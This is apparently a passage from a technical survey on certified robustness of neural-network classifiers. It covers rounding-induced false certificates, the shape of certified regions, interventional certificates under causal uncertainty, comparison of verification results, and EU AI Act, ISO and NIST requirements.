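Rounding, which most proofs ignore, is a known cause of false certificates. The common 32-bit floating-point format stores only about seven significant digits. Near one million, it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. Adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 therefore gives 1,000,000 again, and then subtracting 1,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 0.03.

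Murray used this effect to attack the Lipschitz certifier described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). The certifier has a computer-checked proof of correctness, intended to rule out mistakes in both the code and the mathematics, but the proof assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people use in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, he searched around every certified test image and found none.

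He then changed the MNIST network's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the corresponding amount from the final scores. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, but in 32-bit arithmetic they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued there).

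Allowing for rounding fixes the problem. Murray's own certifier does this, and it rejects every certificate that his attacks refuted. It loses little certified accuracy, except on the CIFAR-10 network.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier's bounds can be correct for a network's exact output and still be wrong for the deployed network's output. They argue that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of has this weakness.

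It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Le and Cao cite a benchmark on which 3% of the verdicts were wrong, but Manino and colleagues built it to target rounding errors. Murray's searches suggest that the risk is small for ordinarily trained networks at the usual radii. A company that certifies another party's network has more reason to worry, because the supplier controls the weights.

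### The shape of the certified region

Most certified accuracies use a region of fixed shape, such as all points within an ℓ∞ distance of ε. Other methods look for the largest box around an input in which the prediction stays the same, and the box can have a different width for each feature. In *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) call a box a sound certification if the input can move anywhere inside it without changing the prediction.

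Which of two boxes is larger depends on how one measures size. Suppose one box allows the first feature to move by 0.1 either way and the second by 0.9, while another allows both to move by 0.25. The first box has a larger area (0.36 versus 0.25) but guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius (0.1 versus 0.25).

With many features, volume becomes a very poor guide to how much protection a certificate gives. Consider a box around a 784-pixel image that allows every pixel to change by the same amount. If the allowed change is halved for 392 of the pixels and multiplied by 2.1 for the others, the box's volume grows about 200 million times, even though half of the pixels are protected only half as well as before.

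Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, note that most existing methods for computing such boxes maximise volume. They propose maximising the apothem instead, which is the distance from a box's centre to its nearest side. Their algorithm finds the box with the largest apothem using a number of verifier calls proportional to the diameter of the input space. They prove that no algorithm based on verifier calls can achieve the same for volume, even if the calls take no computing time.

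In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the shortest edge of the new method's boxes was at least twice as long as in earlier work. This improves the guarantee for the worst-protected feature, although the earlier methods were optimising something else. Only the way of choosing the region has changed, so the result does not mean that the networks are twice as robust.

A larger certified region is not always better. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, points out that an expert might also label a verifier's counterexample differently from the original image, so a missing certificate doesn't always indicate a fault in the network.

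### Certificates for wrong predictions

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet guarantee security, partly because a wrong prediction or an already attacked input can still receive a certificate. Their extreme example is a classifier that always returns the same class, so its certificates have unlimited radius even where its predictions are wrong.

An ordinary classifier can have the same problem. Suppose it takes a single number and returns "positive" above zero and "negative" below. It correctly classifies a genuine input of 0.2 as positive, with a certified radius of 0.2. An attacker moves the input by 0.5 to −0.3, where the classifier returns "negative" with a certified radius of 0.3. A system that accepts only predictions with a radius of at least 0.25 would reject the genuine input and accept the attacked one.

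The system's rule does protect against attackers who can move inputs by at most 0.25. The original input then lies within the certified radius of any altered input that the system accepts, so the prediction must be the same for both. The attack in the example succeeded because it moved the input farther than the certified radius, and the user cannot determine from a certificate how far an attacker has moved an input.

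Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a classifier that always returns the same class would do badly on a balanced benchmark. This is the strongest reply to Cullen and colleagues, and it supports using certified accuracy to compare classifiers. It doesn't help users decide whether to trust an individual prediction, because they don't have the true label for a new input, as researchers do for their test images.

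Suppose that, at some radius, a classifier is certified and correct on 60% of test inputs and certified but wrong on another 5%. Its certified accuracy is 60%. If the inputs resemble the test set and nobody has altered them, a certified prediction is correct in 60 of 65 cases, or about 92% of the time. Calculating that share requires the 5% figure, which certified accuracy leaves out. An attacker can make the share much lower by sending mostly inputs that are certified for the wrong class.

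### Causal models that fit the same data

Interventional certificates have a more basic problem, which is that data may not determine the causal model, as in the earlier example of income and savings. This can have an extreme effect on R_int. Suppose half of the people in a survey sleep badly, and headaches affect 90% of them but only 10% of those who sleep well. A classifier that predicts headaches for everyone who sleeps badly, and only for them, is 90% accurate. The intervention set contains every change to the mechanism that determines sleep.

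If poor sleep causes headaches, no such change affects how often headaches follow from poor sleep, and R_int is 90%. If headaches cause poor sleep, the worst change makes people with headaches sleep well and everyone else sleep badly, and R_int is 0%. Both models fit the survey perfectly, and a larger survey would not help choose between them. Wijk and colleagues allow for uncertainty in the probability tables, but this doesn't solve the problem because the arrow itself may point the wrong way. Lafrance and colleagues' check with alternative graphs is only a partial solution because it covers only a few of the graphs that might fit.

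Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a general limit on how accurately a learner can predict the outcomes of interventions when different models fit the data equally well. If two such models predict different outcomes for 40% of the allowed interventions, the learner's prediction for each of those interventions can match at most one model. For at least one of the two models, the learner must therefore be wrong on at least 20% of the allowed interventions if that model is true, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce this figure.

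Researchers can compute a bound that holds for every model that fits the data, or carry out interventions to rule some models out.

### Bounding the risk over every model that fits

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, take the first approach for linear models. The inputs X and the target Y follow

> X = A + η, Y = β·X + ξ,

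where A is a shift that differs between populations, β is the causal effect of X on Y, and η and ξ are noise. The two noise terms may be correlated, for example because a hidden disease affects both. Only A changes between populations.

Suppose X is the level of a marker in the blood, Y is the severity of an illness, and severity rises by one unit on average for each unit of the marker. The marker may cause the illness (β = 1), or a hidden disease may raise both (β = 0). The marker may also be protective (β = −1) if the hidden disease has a strong enough effect in the other direction. We cannot distinguish these cases using data from one hospital.

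Data from a second hospital can determine β, the effect of a one-unit increase in the marker on severity, if its patients differ from the first hospital's only by a shift in the marker. If the marker is 2 units higher there on average, β is 1 when severity is also 2 units higher and 0 when severity is unchanged. With many inputs, the data determine β only in the directions in which the training populations differ.

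For the remaining directions, Kostin and colleagues assume a limit C on the size of β and calculate the worst error over all values that fit. With only one hospital and C = 1, a predictor that multiplies the marker by b has a worst-case squared error of

> error in the original hospital + s(1 + |b|)²,

where s is the largest allowed average squared shift. Suppose the original error is 0.5 for b = 1, the best predictor without a shift, and 1.5 for b = 0, which ignores the marker. For s = 0.1, the worst-case errors are 0.9 and 1.6, so using the marker is better. For s = 1, they are 4.5 and 2.5, so ignoring it is better. The general result is similar. Under large shifts in new directions, the best predictor does not use those directions at all.

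Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene-expression data from single cells. In each task, a model predicted the activity of one gene from the three other genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out, and the test data included varying shares of cells with a different gene knocked out. They used 28 target genes, with three training sets for each.

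When the tests contained only the knockout seen in training, the best results came from two existing methods for robustness to interventions, anchor regression and DRIG. When the tests included some unseen knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did best. Its lead over the existing robust methods grew with the share of unseen knockouts. So even among methods designed for interventions, the ranking depends on whether the training data contain the kind of change that occurs later.

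The theory requires linear effects, shifts that add to the inputs, and no interventions on the target or the hidden causes. The user must also supply the limit C and cannot confirm it from the data. In the marker example with b = 1 and s = 1, raising C from 1 to 2 raises the worst-case error from 4.5 to 9.5. The gene experiment shows that the predictor can work when the assumptions hold only roughly, but those results are measurements, not certified bounds.

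### Intervening until the models agree

Khanzadeh and colleagues take the second approach. Their method starts with all candidate models that fit the observations and finds the lowest-cost intervention for which two of them predict different outcomes. It carries out that intervention on the real system, discards every candidate that predicted the wrong outcome, and repeats until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the initial candidates, every remaining one correctly predicts the outcome of all interventions below that cost. The remaining candidates may still differ in other ways, but the user does not need to identify the true one.

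The main experiment examines what a neural network has learned from images of three handwritten digits, where a digit counts as large if it is at least 5. If the first digit is small, the network should report whether the second is large; otherwise, it should report whether the third is large. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could use either shape or colour. Standard networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues changed one digit's shape or colour, the networks' answers were wrong, judged by shape, 26% of the time. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced this error rate to 3%.

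The method was then used to audit 18 specially built networks on ten images each. It could recolour digits or replace them, and it treated two predictions as equal if their output probabilities differed by at most 0.05. In the main test, it needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at about an eighth of the total cost of trying random interventions under the same stopping rule. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images. For those images, all 1,728 runs across the experiment's settings produced a correct certificate. For the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

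A wrong set of candidates can go unnoticed, as happened with three of the networks. In every candidate, a particular internal unit carried information about the first digit to the output, but these networks used a separate path. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed interventions on internal units with a larger cost limit, 97% of the runs ended with a wrong certificate. The method tests only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all predicted the same results for that unit.

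The remedy is to test a certificate on some random interventions after it is issued. Twenty of them exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. If a certificate is wrong for 10% of the allowed interventions, about 30 random ones will expose it with 95% probability. If it is wrong for 1%, this takes about 300.

A certificate of this kind concerns what we know about the system, so a correct one may show that a network relies on colour when it should use shape. It covers interventions around one observed image and, unlike R_int, doesn't bound accuracy over a population. The method also requires permission to intervene. Recolouring a digit is easy, but a hospital that wants to know how its classifier would perform under a new testing policy may have to try the policy on real patients.

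## Which certified results can be compared

Under the ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), mathematical proofs that two networks' outputs are stable can be compared accurately only if the networks perform the same task and the proofs cover the same domain of inputs and have the same objective. A slightly broader version of this rule, which includes interventions, is that two certificates are directly comparable when they protect the same quantity over the same changes under the same assumptions. Few pairs of published results meet this condition, but a weaker one is often enough.

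### When one guarantee implies another

A guarantee over a set of changes also holds over any subset of them. A network with 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore has at least 60% robust accuracy at 2/255. In the simplified hospital, if the worst-case accuracy is 54% over all policies that test 10% to 50% of healthy patients, accuracy is at least 54% under any policy that tests 10% to 30%.

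The same reasoning applies to the other two parts of the rule. If a classifier is wrong in at most 10% of cases, false negatives make up at most 10% of cases, but a limit on false negatives does not limit false positives. A bound over every causal graph that fits the data also holds for each of those graphs, but a bound for one graph may not hold for the others.

One certificate therefore implies another if it is at least as strong in all three respects. Often a certificate is stronger than another in one respect and weaker in a different one. Suppose one supplier guarantees 70% accuracy under an assumed causal graph, and a second guarantees 60% under every graph that fits the data. Neither guarantee implies the other, and a buyer has to decide how much to trust the assumed graph.

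A classifier with a better guarantee can still be less robust. Suppose classifier A has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius 8/255 and classifier B has 55% at 2/255. A has the better guarantee at 2/255, because its certified accuracy also holds at smaller radii. B could still be more robust there, since 55% is only a lower bound, but an attack that reduced B's accuracy at 2/255 to 58% would rule this out. For interventions, a simulated policy change that reduced B's accuracy below A's certified accuracy would do the same, provided that both classifiers are judged in the same causal model.

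### Converting between distances

If no feature of an input changes by more than ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is at most √d × ε, where d is the number of features. The length reaches this limit when every feature changes by the full ε. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

> r/√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. The earlier smoothing example had an ℓ2 radius of 0.64, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/55.4 ≈ 0.0115, or 2.9/255. Stored colour values change in whole steps of 1/255, so the guarantee covers a change of up to two steps in every value, but not three.

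No single feature can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so an ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of ε. In general it guarantees no larger ℓ2 radius, because an attacker could put the whole change into one feature.

Here are three of the best certified results on CIFAR-10, each converted to the other distance.

| Certified result | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
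|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.141 | 0.65/255 |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | 0.008 | 2/255 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 0.031 | 8/255 |

The first result has the largest ℓ2 radius and the smallest ℓ∞ radius, so the table does not rank it above or below the other two. Although its ℓ∞ radius is less than one colour step, the result covers one-step changes to any 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values, because such a change has an ℓ2 length of √1,296/255 = 36/255.

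A converted radius is a worst case over all classifiers with the original certificate, and a particular network may withstand much larger perturbations. A small converted radius is therefore weak evidence that a network would do badly if verified directly in the other distance. The loss from conversion also grows with image size. The ImageNet classifier in the verification competition has 150,528 input values, so √d is 388, and even an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of less than one colour step.

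Units need checking too. Some developers rescale pixel values before feeding them to a network. If they divide by 0.25 and measure the radius on the rescaled values, a reported radius of 0.4 is only 0.1 on the original scale.

### Why a radius does not convert into a change of mechanism

The factor √d exists because both distances measure how far one input moves. A change of mechanism alters probabilities, and the same change can move inputs by any distance. Suppose the simplified hospital raises its testing rate for healthy patients from 10% to 50%. Each affected record moves by 1 if test orders are coded as 0 or 1, and by 40 if the record instead lists a price of €40 for the test. A classifier whose cut-off is adjusted to match makes the same mistakes under both codings, so R_int is 54% for both, but the radius needed to cover the change is 40 times larger when the record lists the price.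 In the car-insurance case, no radius covers the change in cushioning, because it moves no input.

An adversarial certificate can be converted into an interventional one when the causal model limits how far inputs move and the labels stay the same, because the implication proved earlier then applies. In the lending example, savings equal income plus other factors. If an economic change raises or lowers each applicant's income by at most t, savings change by the same amount as income, and each applicant moves an ℓ2 distance of at most √2 × t. If nobody's correct label changes, a certified radius of 0.64 covers every such change with t up to 0.45.

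The causal model can also supply the share of inputs that move. If the hospital tests half of its healthy patients instead of a tenth, another 40% of healthy patients, or 36% of all patients, get a test order, and no other record changes. The classifier has a certified accuracy of 90% at radius 0.3. The bound that Campi and colleagues proved adds the 10% of records without a correct certificate to the 36% that move too far, so the error is at most 46%. This equals the true worst case over the allowed policies. The certificate alone cannot give this bound, because the 36% comes from the causal model.

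### Fixed properties and different tools

This year's verification competition made results comparable by setting the problems in advance. Ladner and colleagues define each problem as a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool themselves on cloud machines that cost the same.

Even making sure that tools were judged on the same property took some care. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample that satisfied only the relaxed limits, and both answers could in principle count as correct. This year, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers still allowed a small tolerance on the network's output, but they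 did not mark another tool's proof as wrong because of a counterexample that needed this tolerance.

The competition also needed a scoring rule to produce a ranking. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, or group of related problems, received 100. Each benchmark therefore had equal weight, however many problems it contained. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track. These were the top seven tools there:

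| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |

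α,β-CROWN comes first by score, by proofs and by counterexamples. Lower down, the order depends on the scoring. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but finished behind it, with 94 faulty results. Bright solved more problems than NNV or CORA and finished behind both, which is possible because the score weights benchmarks equally. A company that wants to verify one kind of network would learn more from the benchmark closest to its own case than from the overall score.

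The competition ranks tools. Ranking networks requires fixing the tool and time limit and varying the networks. Ladner and colleagues report such figures for three pairs of networks, each consisting of a standard network and a wider version. In all three pairs, including the one described earlier, the timeouts leave it unclear which network can be certified on more inputs. For the other two pairs, the ranges from certified accuracy alone to certified accuracy plus timeouts overlap. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the range is 35.49% to 36.83% for the standard network and 34.60% to 35.92% for the wider one. On Tiny ImageNet, the ranges are 27.81% to 30.17% and 28.35% to 32.36%, respectively.

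A similar competition for interventional certificates would have to fix the classifier, the causal model, the intervention set and the bad event. It could show which algorithm computes the tightest bounds, but it wouldn't test whether the causal model is right, because every tool would take it as given.

### Reading a table with both criteria

Suppose a hospital is choosing among four classifiers that use a scan and the patient's record. In this invented table, the adversarial column covers changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel of the scan, and the interventional column covers any policy that tests 10% to 50% of healthy patients. Each range runs from the guaranteed accuracy to the lowest accuracy found with any attack or simulated policy, so the true worst case lies between them.

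| Classifier | Adversarial criterion | Interventional criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70–74% | 55–58% |
| B | 60–66% | 68–71% |
| C | 52–57% | 60–65% |
| D | 58–72% | 50–54% |

B beats C under both criteria because B's lower bound is above C's upper bound on each, so the hospital can drop C without deciding which criterion matters more. A is better than B against attacks but worse under policy changes, so neither ranks above the other. A is better than D under policy changes, but their adversarial ranges overlap. Running the verifier longer on D, or attacking D harder, might settle that comparison.

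In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest comparing defences by plotting them on a chart with one axis per attribute, such as accuracy and adversarial robustness. A defence that is better on one axis but worse on another does not count as an improvement. They also describe results in the field as "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods, and call for standardised benchmarks.

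The ranges in the table don't account for sampling error or uncertainty about the causal graph. With 1,000 test images, a figure near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, so confirming B's narrow lead over C against attacks would take a larger test set. The interventional column assumes one causal graph. If another graph fits the data equally well and gives B a worst-case accuracy of only 45%, the hospital can't rely on the 68%. A more complete table would show the lowest figure over all plausible graphs alongside the figure for the preferred one. Comparing training methods instead of finished classifiers would also require several random seeds per method.

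Neither column covers an attack on a scan after the testing policy has changed. To cover that case, one would compute the certified accuracy in each population that the allowed policies can produce and take the lowest. If the current policy is among those allowed, the result can't exceed the true worst-case accuracy under either criterion alone.

### Whether buyers and regulators need one score

A hospital has to buy one classifier, and a regulator has to approve or refuse it. A single score, defined in advance, would let them decide even when a table of results leaves A and B unranked. It would also stop suppliers from advertising only the column that suits them.

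The score depends on how the hospital combines the columns. If it takes a weighted average of the guaranteed figures, A scores higher when the adversarial criterion gets more than about 57% of the weight, and B scores higher when it gets less. If the hospital judges each classifier by its worse column, B scores higher, with 60% to A's 55%. If it requires at least 50% in each column, both pass. The proofs establish the four guaranteed figures but give no reason to prefer one of these rules.

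Choosing a rule requires a view on how likely each kind of change is and how much harm it would do. For example, protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*). Which measure of performance to protect also varies. A filter that selects safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones, while a shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may tolerate false alarms. Vassilev and colleagues see no mathematically best trade-off in most cases and leave organisations to set their own priorities.

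A single score is reasonable for one purchase, where the buyer knows the risks and can publish the weights. For regulation, a separate minimum for each criterion seems better. A classifier that scores 95% under one criterion and 10% under the other has an equal-weight average of 52.5%, which hides its near-total failure under the second. Minimums are also policy choices, but they keep such a failure visible and still produce a yes-or-no answer.

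### What current rules require

The main legal requirement in Europe is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in medical devices, hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties trying to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate.

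*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches paragraph 4 with what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes distribution shift, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. The interventional criterion therefore fits best under paragraph 4 and the adversarial criterion under paragraph 5. Both fit only loosely, because the Act separates accidental causes from deliberate ones, while the two criteria differ in what changes and when. One of the paper's examples of distribution shift is a hospital's new X-ray machine. If the machine alters every image only slightly and the diagnoses stay the same, an adversarial certificate covers this accidental change. Drivers who hide accidents from an insurer act deliberately, but a certificate for small input changes may give no guarantee for the resulting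 population.

Part of paragraph 4 explicitly addresses a causal process, requiring systems that keep learning after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs. Even there, the Act does not require a causal model or a simulated intervention. Tamponi and colleagues note that Article 15 sets no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds for robustness. Paragraph 3 requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but it imposes no equivalent duty for robustness. A supplier could submit either kind of certificate as evidence, but Article 15 requires neither. The supplier would also have to show how the certificate applies to the whole product because, as Nolte and colleagues note, the Act regulates systems while most research concerns models.

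These obligations do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment now in force moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and education. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and cites missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A supplier that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026, the EU had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

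Auditors may ask for more than the Act specifies. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checking whether a supplier has stress-tested its system, monitors changes in the data and evaluates how they affect the system's behavior. That evaluation could include simulated interventions. Lafrance and colleagues showed in a survey simulation that monitoring inputs is a weaker check.

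The ISO/IEC standard belongs with the adversarial criterion. It recommends a stability criterion for classification, under which a decision must stay the same for every input in a stated domain. The changes may be natural, such as a patient lying at a slightly different angle in a scanner, but the proof still covers only the network's output on a set of inputs. The prediction must stay the same whether or not it is correct, and the criterion does not require a bound on accuracy in a population produced by changed mechanisms. The standard also distinguishes local properties, which apply around one test input, from global ones, which hold for all possible inputs. Even a global proof of stability would not account for the change in cushioning.

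The NIST report covers only attacks and explicitly excludes failures that arise without an adversary. It still covers much more than the adversarial criterion, including corrupted training data, theft of private information and malicious instructions to language models. Its guidance is voluntary, sets no acceptable level of risk and does not call for interventional evidence. Vassilev and colleagues think formal proofs could provide much-needed guarantees for high-risk uses of neural networks. They add that in fields such as avionics, the high cost of these proofs has largely confined them to applications where regulations require them.
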